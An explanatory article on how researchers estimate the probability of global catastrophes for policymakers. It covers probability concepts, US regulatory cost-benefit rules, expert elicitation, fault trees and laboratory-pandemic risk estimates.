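# When policymakers ask for quantified risk: supplying numbers or contesting the framing

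## What is being asked when a policymaker wants to know how likely a catastrophe is?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously damage civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, abrupt climate change and new technologies such as artificial intelligence. Existential risk is a narrower term for the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Governments that prepare for such events often ask researchers how likely the events are, and the researchers often doubt that they can supply a sound number. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what officials want the number for.

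In December 2022 the US Congress wrote this request into law in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (Title 6 of the U.S. Code). Under the Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress a report on these risks every ten years, including expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Congress asked for separate estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it attached no such condition to the cumulative figure. Officials must also write plans for looking after the population in a catastrophe, and anyone dividing staff and money among several hazards can use a probability for each.

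*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Not every assessment includes a probability because, the researchers explained, the evidence on many of these risks is too sparse, and AI is entirely novel. They described how each hazard could unfold and what it could do to human life, ecosystems, social stability and human capability. Their closing comparison plots the six by the geographic extent of the consequences and the quality of the evidence, but not by likelihood.

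The answer depends partly on what counts as a "catastrophe". The statute counts only human extinction as an existential risk. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, sets the threshold for global catastrophe at the collapse of modern global civilisation. RAND discusses a paper submitted to the United Nations disaster-reduction office that sets a much lower threshold, at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. RAND points out that global catastrophes have already happened by that measure, including the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 and several wars and famines. Researchers can count those events, but they have no past collapses of modern civilisation to count, so the choice of definition strongly affects what sort of number the official can get.

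### Two meanings of probability

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a survey that first appeared in 2020, distinguish two things a researcher can mean by a probability. On the frequentist account it reflects how often something happens over many repetitions. An insurer who says that one house in 300 burns down each year means it in this sense and can point to the houses. On the subjective, or Bayesian, account a probability states how strongly somebody believes that a thing will happen. Such a belief still has to answer to evidence. The researcher starts from a prior, the probability assigned before the new evidence comes in, gives reasons for it, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

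P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E the evidence, and P(H | E) the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in.

When an event has never happened, frequentists have no occurrences to count and Bayesians have little evidence for updating their priors. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, imagine a disaster with a true annual probability of 0.004 and 100 years of records. There is about a 67% chance (0.996 to the power of 100) that the records show no disaster.

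Suppose two analysts both think the annual probability of a catastrophe is either 0.4% or 0.04%. One gives the two hypotheses even odds, while the other is 90% sure of the higher figure. After a century without a catastrophe, Bayes' theorem lowers the first analyst's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 41%, and the second's from 90% to 86%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet they still disagree as widely as when they began. In most sciences further evidence would bring their views closer, but in this field evidence is so scarce that, as Beard and colleagues observe, the prior (what each analyst believed at the start) carries disproportionate weight.

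A researcher can try to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a reference class, a set of similar past events. This works fairly well for asteroids because astronomers can observe them and model their orbits, although estimating whether an impact would cause human extinction still takes judgement. The reference classes for AI are much weaker. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers one such class, accidents that caused mass deaths, and argues that they provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Most probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are therefore subjective, even when they are stated precisely.

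A single figure also does not show how much its author knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) asks the reader to picture a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. A person who sees only those sides could reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. Someone who had inspected all six sides and found two stars would give the same answer. Both face the randomness of the roll, which risk analysts call aleatoric uncertainty, but the first person also does not know what is on the hidden sides. Analysts call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty, and Lohn takes it to be the dominant kind in AI risk.

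Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when nobody can give probabilities with reasonable confidence. RAND describes a more extreme condition, recognised ignorance, in which people cannot even list the possible outcomes. The RAND researchers caution that low confidence in an estimate means the best current understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low.

### Kinds of answer and their uses

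A researcher who does answer has some choice about the form. Rowe and Beard separate three kinds of claim:

- A quantified estimate is a single numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 million chance each year of an extinction-level asteroid impact.
- A semi-quantified estimate gives a range, a bound, or a verbal term tied to a numerical range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, called it "very unlikely" that climate sensitivity (roughly, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) exceeds 6 degrees, where "very unlikely" stands for a probability of 0 to 10%. Such ranges can be very wide: one for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia runs from 0.001% to 7% a year.
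- A qualitative claim has no probability in it. In the environmental scanning that Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel describe, the assessor draws a simple causal model of how humanity could die out, then searches existing knowledge for developments that bear on each part of it.

Ranking catastrophes by their worst outcome is also qualitative. It leaves out likelihood and cannot distinguish between catastrophes that cause extinction, since all extinctions are presumably equally bad.

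Rowe and Beard name three uses for estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, and the accuracy required falls steeply from the first to the last. Prediction needs a figure close to the truth because somebody will calculate with it, such as an insurer setting a premium or an agency working out whether a protective measure is worth its price. Prioritising can be done with a ranking, since policymakers who know that one catastrophe is more probable than another may not need to know how probable either is.

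Even so, a budget office cannot tell from a ranking whether the first risk is twice as likely as the second or a thousand times as likely, and the two cases would justify very different divisions of the money. Rowe and Beard partly address this problem when they suggest reading quantified estimates as a rough guide to risks that differ by orders of magnitude, and never as precise measurements.

The least demanding use of a number is coordination, which means getting different groups to work together. The number may be a placeholder that lets other research go ahead, or an upper or lower bound that everyone can accept, and agreement matters more than accuracy. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, assumed in a model of biological risk that any global pandemic arising from laboratory research on dangerous pathogens has a one in ten thousand chance of leading to an existential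 catastrophe. According to Rowe and Beard, they wanted a realistic lower bound to support their argument that biosafety is a neglected field, and were not trying to forecast. Rowe and Beard also count as coordination the numbers that researchers produce to reach groups that demand them "whether they are appropriate or not", so some figures in circulation exist because an audience would not otherwise have listened.

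A number made for one use can easily end up in another. Rowe and Beard say that people use a claim "in context" when it directly helps to assign resources to reducing a risk, and "out of context" when they use it for another purpose, such as justifying further research, drawing attention to an issue or setting a discount rate. The economist Nicholas Stern used his figure for human extinction to set a discount rate, which fixes how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. One reason to discount a future benefit is the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it. By Rowe and Beard's account, Stern chose his figure to yield the highest pure discount rate that he thought anyone might justify. The figure later became one of the most widely cited estimates of long-term extinction.

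Calling a figure "out of context" in this sense does not fault the figure itself, which can be adequate for setting a discount rate. The problem arises when someone uses it in a decision about resources without checking whether it suits that purpose. Rowe and Beard recommend that authors state what each probability is for. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) also stress that the context of a probability claim affects which kind of claim is appropriate. Officials could likewise state the purpose when they request a probability.

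### The event and the threshold

"How likely is a catastrophe?" also runs together two questions that call for different expertise. Baum separated them in a 2020 reply to the survey by Beard and colleagues, which he summarised for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, his research group. An event such as a nuclear war or an eruption becomes a catastrophe of the relevant kind only if it passes some threshold of severity. Hence

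P(catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability that the event happens and P₂ the probability that, if it happens, the harm reaches the threshold. P₁ might be a matter for volcanologists or students of military crises. P₂ depends largely on how well the survivors would manage, and needs people who understand food supply, public order and government.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a certain kind of war has a 2% chance of breaking out in the next 30 years. If it does, there is a 70% chance that fewer than 10 million people die, a 25% chance that between 10 million and a billion die, and a 5% chance that more than a billion die. An official who sets the threshold at a billion deaths gets 2% × 5% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. An official who sets it at 10 million adds the last two groups and gets 2% × 30% = 0.6%. The second answer is six times the first, although the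 two officials agree on every fact about the war.

The formula also shows which part of the risk a policy would change. Diplomacy that halves P₁ and a food reserve that halves P₂ reduce the risk equally. Some measures lower one part and raise the other. Baum gives the example of nuclear weapons, which could make a major war less probable but more severe, while disarmament might do the reverse. An official given only a single overall probability could not tell which of the two effects was responsible for it.

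P₂ is usually the harder part to estimate. RAND has only low confidence in current understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction. The threshold may also be uncertain, because nobody knows how many deaths would make recovery impossible. Baum's formula is simplest for a single sudden event and becomes more complicated when several catastrophes happen at once or one builds slowly.

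An analyst can use a probability to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the example, counting only the worst outcome and taking it as exactly a billion deaths, the expected loss is 0.1% of a billion, or a million lives. A food reserve that halved P₂ would save 500,000 lives in expectation. Benefit-cost analysis compares a policy's expected benefits and costs, usually in money, so the analyst would put a price on each death avoided and compare the total with the cost of the reserve. Any error in P₂ carries through to these estimates. If its true value were 0.5% rather than 5%, the reserve would save 50,000 lives in expectation, a tenth as many. Prediction therefore requires an accurate probability, and a researcher who would readily rank two risks may refuse to supply a figure for this kind of calculation.

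### Changing the question

Researchers who refuse to give a probability often propose a different question. In doing so they contest the framing, which is the choice of which question a decision should answer, which outcomes count and who decides. An agriculture ministry, for example, might worry about a volcanic eruption large enough to dim the sun and ruin harvests. If it asks how likely this is, geologists will give it a very small number with a wide margin. If it asks how badly the country would cope, officials will need to know how many months of food the country holds, who would go short first and whether farmers could switch crops in time. They can find out much of this within a year. If the ministry asks what protection would cost, it will look at the price of a larger reserve, and may find that the reserve would also be useful in an ordinary drought. None of these questions is neutral,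 because in the first the problem is the eruption, in the second it is the country's weakness, and the third starts from the remedy.

Several authors replace or revise the question. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* explains the complexities of the risk and evaluates measures that might reduce it, rather than trying to assess the risk itself, which it calls "a daunting objective". Under RAND's four categories of consequence, a disaster with comparatively few deaths can still count as a catastrophe if it brings government and society to a halt. Lohn, who calls probability "often an inappropriate framing of AI risk", would let officials keep their question but also have them ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

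Reframing the question does not always remove the need to estimate likelihood. If the agriculture ministry can afford the food reserve or flood defences but not both, it still needs to know how likely an eruption is. Beard and colleagues hold that quantification is necessary for setting priorities and for weighing one risk against another, as with a technology that has both protective and destructive uses. Baum says much the same about deciding how much attention society should give to global catastrophes relative to everything else. An official who asks "how likely is it?" may be facing such a choice or may only need to fill in a form, and the researcher cannot tell which from the question alone.

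## Why do governments want a number?

In the United States, federal agencies often need a number because presidents have required them for more than forty years to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. An agency can hardly estimate the benefits of regulating against a possible disaster without some idea of how likely the disaster is. Other officials want a figure because they will have to defend a decision later, or because they must divide a fixed sum among several dangers. Some of these officials would accept an answer without a probability.

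### US regulatory review

President Clinton set the present rules in 1993 with Executive Order 12866. An agency that plans a regulation must assess its costs and benefits, including those it can describe only in words. Unless a statute requires otherwise, the agency may adopt the regulation only if it can give reasons to think the benefits justify the costs. For the largest regulations, generally those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency sends a full analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA reviews the draft regulation and can send it back.

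Whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs can depend on how much it lowers the probability of a disaster. Suppose a rule on laboratory containment costs $200 million a year and makes an accidental pandemic that would kill a million people slightly less likely. The agency values each death avoided at $10 million. If the rule lowers the annual probability of the pandemic by 1 in 10,000, it prevents an expected 100 deaths a year, worth $1 billion, or five times its cost. If it lowers the probability by 1 in a million, it prevents an expected one death a year, worth a twentieth of its cost. With only a good description of how laboratory accidents happen, OIRA's reviewers could not tell which estimate is nearer the truth.

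OMB explained how to do such an analysis in Circular A-4, which it issued in September 2003. Agencies should monetise effects where they can, count them in physical units where they cannot, and describe the rest. For a smaller rule, they may only need to describe the main uncertainties, or vary the uncertain inputs one at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds. For a rule with annual effects of more than $1 billion, OMB expects a formal probabilistic analysis. The agency assigns probabilities to the possible values of each uncertain input, and a computer draws from them thousands of times to show the spread of results. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to investigate this method, called Monte Carlo analysis, in the 1990s. In *Not a Sure Thing*, Resources for the Future expected EPA's uncertainty analyses to become more common and sophisticated as the agency responded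 to the circular.

The method fails when nobody can supply the probabilities, and OMB allowed for this in 2003. If the scientific uncertainty is too great, an agency may present several scenarios without assigning them probabilities, along with any evidence that helps readers judge which is most plausible. If it cannot quantify an important benefit, it can calculate how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. US regulatory review therefore does not require agencies to invent a probability for an unprecedented catastrophe. But an agency that presents scenarios without probabilities has no single figure for net benefits to show OIRA, so it has to persuade OIRA in words.

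OMB wrote the scenario provision for uncertain science in general. A proposal in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) would have applied the same idea to catastrophes. Agencies would treat a catastrophic outcome as reasonably foreseeable even if it was unlikely, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture. An agency analysing such an outcome would consult OMB about the method and would at least have to describe alternative scenarios, but not give a probability.

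### The revision of 2023 and its withdrawal

In April 2023 the Biden administration proposed the first revision of Circular A-4 in twenty years. Hay and Xie (2023) compare the draft with the 2003 text in *Circular A-4*, and list the treatment of uncertainty among the parts that OMB revised and expanded. In the final version, issued that November, OMB allowed agencies to count some effects on foreigners living abroad and to give more weight to costs and benefits that fall on particular groups, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025). OMB also told agencies to follow a regulation's effects far enough into the future to capture all of its costs and benefits, and to display important unquantified effects prominently.

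The new default discount rate, 2%, mattered more for distant disasters. OMB's standard rates in 2003 were 3% and 7%. Preventing a billion dollars of damage thirty years from now is worth about $131 million today at 7%, $412 million at 3% and $552 million at 2%. An agency could therefore reject a protective measure under the 2003 circular and approve it under the new one, even if nobody's estimate of the probability had changed.

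The revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. OMB revoked it and reinstated the 2003 circular in a memorandum dated 12 February 2025, according to the White House list of OMB memoranda. Febrizio and colleagues also put the withdrawal in February, but Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, puts it in January. The discrepancy probably arises because President Trump signed the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* on 31 January, directing OMB to make the change (White House, 2025).

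The same list runs to late June 2026 and contains no later memorandum on the circular, so agencies still follow the 2003 text. Cordes (2026), an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, calls the circular a durable framework. Its reach has recently grown. *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (The Spokesman-Review) reports that dozens of formerly independent agencies had to begin coordinating their regulations with OIRA in July 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove their heads at will.

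Lawyers and agencies still dispute how complete an analysis has to be. According to the National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026), the duty to analyse benefits fully comes mainly from the circular and the 1993 order, together with the general legal requirement that agencies give reasons for their actions. The article is about an air-pollution decision in which the EPA put no money value on health benefits. In November 2026, Tax Law Center researchers Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant argued for exempting tax and transfer rules from OIRA's requirement altogether, as Speck (2026) reported in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

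European rules for advanced AI also call for risk estimates, but leave more choice about their form. Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and risks such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk. They may do this quantitatively, semi-quantitatively or qualitatively, so a company can meet the requirement without calculating a numerical probability of catastrophe. It can instead describe a risk as "moderate" or combine "unlikely" with "high impact" in a table. Companies must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, using tiers they define mainly by a model's capabilities.

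### Defending a decision

Regulatory analysis has readers besides the official who makes the decision, and some of them will be looking for mistakes. When OMB (2023) explained its revised circular, it gave the usual reason for analysis, that it helps policymakers reach sound decisions, and added that it helps the public and other branches of government understand the effects of regulations.

Rougier and Crucifix (2014), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, present a simple model of this scrutiny. A risk manager chooses what to do on behalf of the people who will pay for it, and she has to satisfy an auditor they appoint that she chose well. Suppose she is responsible for flood protection and needs to know how high the water in the Thames Estuary could rise by 2100. Her own guess might be somewhere between today's level and two metres higher, which would be hard to defend.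 She therefore consults an expert, whom Rougier and Crucifix define as someone whose judgements she accepts as her own. The auditor will want to know how she picked this person and how she obtained the judgement. In this model, the number is useful to her partly because she can show the auditor the procedure behind it.

Rougier, a statistician, and Crucifix, a climate scientist, argue that an expert in this position has to do three things, the first of which is to answer the question. The risk manager needs to know the total uncertainty, given only the measure she is considering and the scenario she has specified. A scientist who gives a range "assuming that the simulator is correct" leaves out the uncertainty about the simulator, which the risk manager cannot add herself.

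The expert must also take personal responsibility for the judgement. Rougier and Crucifix think the risk manager should treat the reply "according to the recent IPCC report" as worthless, because an expert who gives it has nothing at stake. They value the IPCC's reports as information, but nobody personally stands behind the probabilities in them, and the IPCC's guidance to its authors on uncertainty did not define probability. Rougier and Crucifix define it subjectively, in terms of betting. Giving an event a probability of 0.2 means being willing to pay up to 20 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if the event happens. This test works for a flood but not for human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the money.

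The last requirement is coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability and revising a judgement sensibly when new evidence arrives. Rougier and Crucifix do not expect perfect calculation, and they warn against being too impressed by a precise Bayesian analysis, because it has probably simplified the problem.

An expert who meets all these demands may still lose the job. Rougier and Crucifix imagine a group of climate scientists who spend two days in expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing probability judgements from specialists. By the end, they are 95% confident that the maximum water level in 2100 will be between 0.5 and 2.75 metres above today's. This range is wider than the one they started with, because the discussion exposed uncertainties they had overlooked. It may also be too wide to help the risk manager choose between the measures she could take. Rougier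 and Crucifix fear that she may then pass over the honest scientists for others who advertise a narrow range as a sign of superior expertise.

Officials may exaggerate how hard it is to decide from a range instead of a single number, since the same uncertainty often affects every option. An official choosing between two flood barriers can sometimes establish that one performs better at every plausible water level. The width of the range then hardly matters to that choice, though it matters a great deal if she is deciding how high to build.

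### Numbers as protection

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to quantification when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on their own judgement. An official with secure authority can approve a dam because her engineers recommend it, but one who faces hostile legislators and rival agencies is safer with a calculation whose result anyone following the same rules would have reached, because it seems free of anyone's preferences.

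Porter's main American case is the US Army Corps of Engineers. In 1936 Congress made federal flood-control projects conditional on their benefits exceeding their costs. The Corps had powerful opponents, including railways, electricity companies and other government departments that wanted to build the dams themselves. As they attacked its figures over the following decades, the Corps and its rivals worked out more detailed and uniform rules for counting benefits. Porter contrasts the Corps with the French state engineers, who also calculated costs and benefits but belonged to an elite that could keep more discretion. The Corps adopted strict methods largely because it had to defend its choices against people who wanted to overturn them, not because economists had persuaded it that cost-benefit analysis was the best way to choose a dam.

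Public reaction to the US circulars fits this account. In 2023, OMB asked for comments on drafts of Circular A-4, which covers regulations, and Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programmes. Robinson counts 4,492 comments on A-4 and 50 on A-94. She suspects the gap is at least partly because regulations impose direct costs on industries, which often fight them, while the cost of a spending programme is harder to see. If she is right, people argue most about the method of calculation when an identifiable opponent stands to lose money.

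If Porter is right, a subjective probability of catastrophe may be little use to the officials who most want one. Rougier and Crucifix ask the expert to stand behind a personal judgement, but officials under attack want a figure that does not look like anyone's judgement. A flood agency can show a critic its river records, but an official who says the annual risk of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 10,000 will have to admit, if pressed, that the figure rests on the opinions of several specialists. A formal elicitation would give her some protection, because she could point to a procedure, but a critic could still attack the choice of specialists. Porter's cases are mostly about insurance, accounting and public works, where there was plenty to count, so extending his thesis to unprecedented catastrophes is an inference, not something he documented.

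### Dividing the money

An official with a fixed budget has a reason to want numbers even if people trust her judgment, because she has to compare very different dangers on a common scale. The UK's National Risk Register, for instance, places such dangers on one chart of likelihood and impact.

Suppose two programmes each cost $10 million a year. One improves flood defences and lowers the annual probability of a flood that would kill 10,000 people from 1% to 0.9%, which saves an expected 10 lives a year. The other halves the annual probability of a pandemic that would kill 50 million people, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, which saves an expected 250. An official whose only aim is to save lives should fund the pandemic programme. But if the pandemic were a hundred times less likely to begin with, halving its probability would save only 2.5 expected lives a year, and the flood defences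 would be the better purchase.

A hundredfold error is plausible for such events, because the published range for accidental nuclear war that Rowe and Beard cite spans a factor of 7,000. The official can probably trust the flood figure to within a much smaller margin. She therefore needs the most help with the figure for these other events, which is the one researchers are least able to supply.

Some choices reduce the risk of one catastrophe but raise the risk of another. Baum gives the example of nuclear power, which reduces global warming by replacing fossil fuels but can make nuclear war more likely by helping weapons to spread. A government deciding whether to build reactors has to weigh these effects, along with cleaner air, the risk of a meltdown and citizens' objections. To do so, it needs to know how much the reactors would change each risk.

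### How often does a number decide the matter?

All these explanations assume that officials want the number in order to use it. Baum's experience as an analyst of global catastrophic risk suggests that in his field, officials often do not ask for one. In many other areas, he observes, decision-makers commission the risk analysis, so it has at least a clear path to the decision. Studies of global catastrophe usually begin with researchers who care about the subject and then have to find an audience. Government institutions for managing risk mostly deal with local and more probable events. The people whose decisions could matter most, such as the leaders of nuclear-armed states, tend not to think in terms of risk analysis.

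Porter's thesis would predict this last observation, since a head of state deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons does not have to justify the decision to an auditor first. Secrecy and lack of time would explain it equally well. Baum was also writing in 2019, three years before Congress passed a law requiring regular reports on global catastrophic risk, including likelihoods. American analysts of these risks now have an official audience that they lacked then.

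Officials do not always treat a number as indispensable, even when the law requires one. The formal demand for figures is stronger in federal rulemaking than anywhere else in American government. Yet Robinson, who has worked on US regulatory analyses for over forty years, told OMB in 2023 that agencies often ignored parts of the circular. They issued many major regulations without a reasonably complete estimate of benefits and costs, and some without quantifying any benefits. She could not say how much of this was due to missing data, lack of time, disagreement with the requirements or fear of undermining a policy that the administration favoured.

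Robinson and Baum report what they have seen as analysts, and neither surveyed officials about what they want. Their evidence better supports the claim that officials can act without a number than any claim about how many would prefer one. Baum has responded by studying the decision-makers as well as the risks, including the institutions they work in and the goals they already have. Sometimes he explains to them directly why global catastrophes matter. At other times he looks for measures that would reduce the risk and also serve a purpose the officials already care about. He borrows this approach from specialists in natural hazards, who call it mainstreaming. For example, a food reserve that a ministry builds against drought would also help after a large eruption.

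## How reliable are the numbers researchers can supply?

Competent researchers can differ by a factor of a thousand or more about the probability of the same catastrophe. Beard and colleagues examined where such probabilities came from in 66 sources covering 13 kinds of hazard. In 45% of the sources, including every one on AI, the authors relied at least partly on their own or someone else's opinion, without citing a specific model, body of data or analytical argument.

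Beard and colleagues also rated the available methods on four criteria. A rigorous method makes good use of the limited evidence available and can incorporate more as it arrives. A method that handles uncertainty well lets researchers state how confident they are and helps them notice their own biases. Accessibility depends on the time and skill a method requires, which matters because most groups in the field are small. Utility depends on whether the results are credible and help officials choose between policies.

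| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
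| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted expert opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Proponents of the doomsday argument estimate the risk of human extinction without evidence about any particular hazard. They reason that we are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all the humans who will ever live, so the total is probably less than 20 times the number born so far. Depending on their other assumptions, their estimates range from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity dies out within the next 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it dies out within the next century.

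In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum observes that the methods rated as giving better results are generally also rated as harder to use. Weighted expert opinion is an exception, with poor ratings throughout. The ratings are informal judgements by a few evaluators, who could not compare the estimates with what eventually happened, so they reflect how sound the methods look rather than how accurate they have proved.

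In their reply, Beard and colleagues accepted that researchers have to trade rigour against accessibility, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. Their original review supports this. Most people can learn to judge how uncertain they are with a few hours of training, yet few of those who published opinions about catastrophe reported any. Many also didn't explain their reasoning, which would have taken almost no effort. Beard and colleagues attribute this to concern for reputation, because authors seem less credible when they admit uncertainty and risk being proved wrong when they explain their reasoning. They also found researchers repeating weak estimates when better ones existed. For example, one widely cited figure for very large eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic.

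### Building an estimate from parts

The simplest method is to count past events. Researchers have based estimates on such counts for eruptions, asteroid impacts, solar storms and even particle physics experiments.

When the record contains only small events, an analyst can fit a curve to them and extend it to larger ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries this with a published list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The data follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause human extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the curve has to hold for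 another seven. If an analyst uses a factor of 10 when the true factor is 20, the error doubles with each order of magnitude, and after seven the estimate is more than a hundred times too high.

An event with no precedent may still be the last link in a chain of events that do have precedents. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along the chain:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

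Martin Hellman multiplied four probabilities to estimate the risk that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 leads to nuclear war. Analysts go wrong when they treat the steps in such a chain as independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5 to the power of six is 1.6%). Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked the correlation between the stages, since a candidate strong enough to survive one is more likely to survive the next.

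A fault tree combines several chains. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes, then the causes of those. If several failures must all happen, an AND gate joins them and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, an OR gate joins them, and the analyst can add their probabilities when these are small. Suppose a virus can escape from a laboratory in two ways. Either a worker catches it (1% a year) and nobody notices at the time (20%), or somebody ships live virus, believing it is dead (0.5% a year), and the laboratory that receives it lacks proper containment (10%). The branches contribute 0.2% and 0.05%, or about 0.25% a year in total. A safety officer can see from the tree that halving the share of infections that go unnoticed would reduce the risk more than preventing every mistaken shipment.

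Fault trees deal badly with a cause that affects several parts of the system at once. Suppose the laboratory is short of staff one year in ten, and that tired workers both catch more infections and miss more of them. In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws staffing as a separate variable with arrows to the other two, and gives each of those a table of its probabilities in good years and bad. Say the chance of infection is 5.5% in an understaffed year and 0.5% in any other, and the chance of missing an infection is 65% and 15%. The averages are still 1% and 20%, as in the fault tree. But the probability of an unnoticed infection is now

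0.1 × 5.5% × 65% + 0.9 × 0.5% × 15% = 0.43%

which is more than twice the 0.2% in the fault tree. The analyst can also reason backwards through the network. If blood tests later reveal that a worker caught the virus, the probability that the laboratory was understaffed that year rises from 10% to 55%.

Even this small network needs five figures, which somebody has to supply, often with little evidence. When Beard and colleagues did their review, nobody had yet applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. They gave their highest rating to adapting large established models, such as those of the climate or of pandemic influenza. But scientists did not build most of these models to study catastrophes, so an analyst who sees a disastrous result at the edge of the range may not know whether to treat it as a warning or as a failure of the model.

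### Asking experts

Pooling many opinions can cancel out individual mistakes if people judge independently and do not share a bias. Researchers in a small field who read one another's work, and sometimes fill in the survey at the same conference, hardly meet these conditions. Multiplying medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts put the probability of superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the probability that it would then cause human extinction at 90%, 10% and 50%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%. But the experts' own overall probabilities of extinction from superintelligent AI are 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

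Structured elicitation is meant to improve the judgements before anyone combines them. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, a panel of experts answers questions separately. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and asks those who gave extreme answers to justify them. The experts then revise their figures, often over several rounds, and ideally converge. In a newer procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), the experts discuss their differences openly but give their final estimates anonymously, and nobody presses them to agree.

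Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. It has outperformed simple averaging in several studies, but nobody can write test questions that closely resemble a question about an unprecedented catastrophe.

How the interviewer asks can matter a great deal. David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and many rejected the idea outright. He challenged them to name a fundamental reason why it could not happen, then asked what properties such a disease would need. By the end they had reached reasonable consensus. One still called it impossible, but could now explain that this was because he or she believed public health measures would always stop the disease in time. Another elicitation, on sea-level rise, left the experts "exceedingly uncertain" about the main question, according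 to the researchers who ran it. A good procedure can bring out what experts know and how unsure they are, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Panels can also go wrong when members agree for the sake of harmony or when discussion pushes them towards the extremes.

### Two estimates of a laboratory-caused pandemic

Around 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and a second group altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in influenza research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that after a public outcry, the scientists agreed in January 2012 to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. In October 2014, the US health department paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza and certain other viruses more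 dangerous. Critics and defenders of the research then tried to calculate the risk that it would start a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used a chain with two links:

P(pandemic) = P(a worker catches the virus) × P(it spreads worldwide, given that infection)

For the first link, they used US government records of accidents with dangerous pathogens. Workers in high-containment laboratories had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the second, they used published models that put the probability of global spread at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does this work. They also used records from a US research institute, which count hours worked instead of laboratories, and got a risk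 of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

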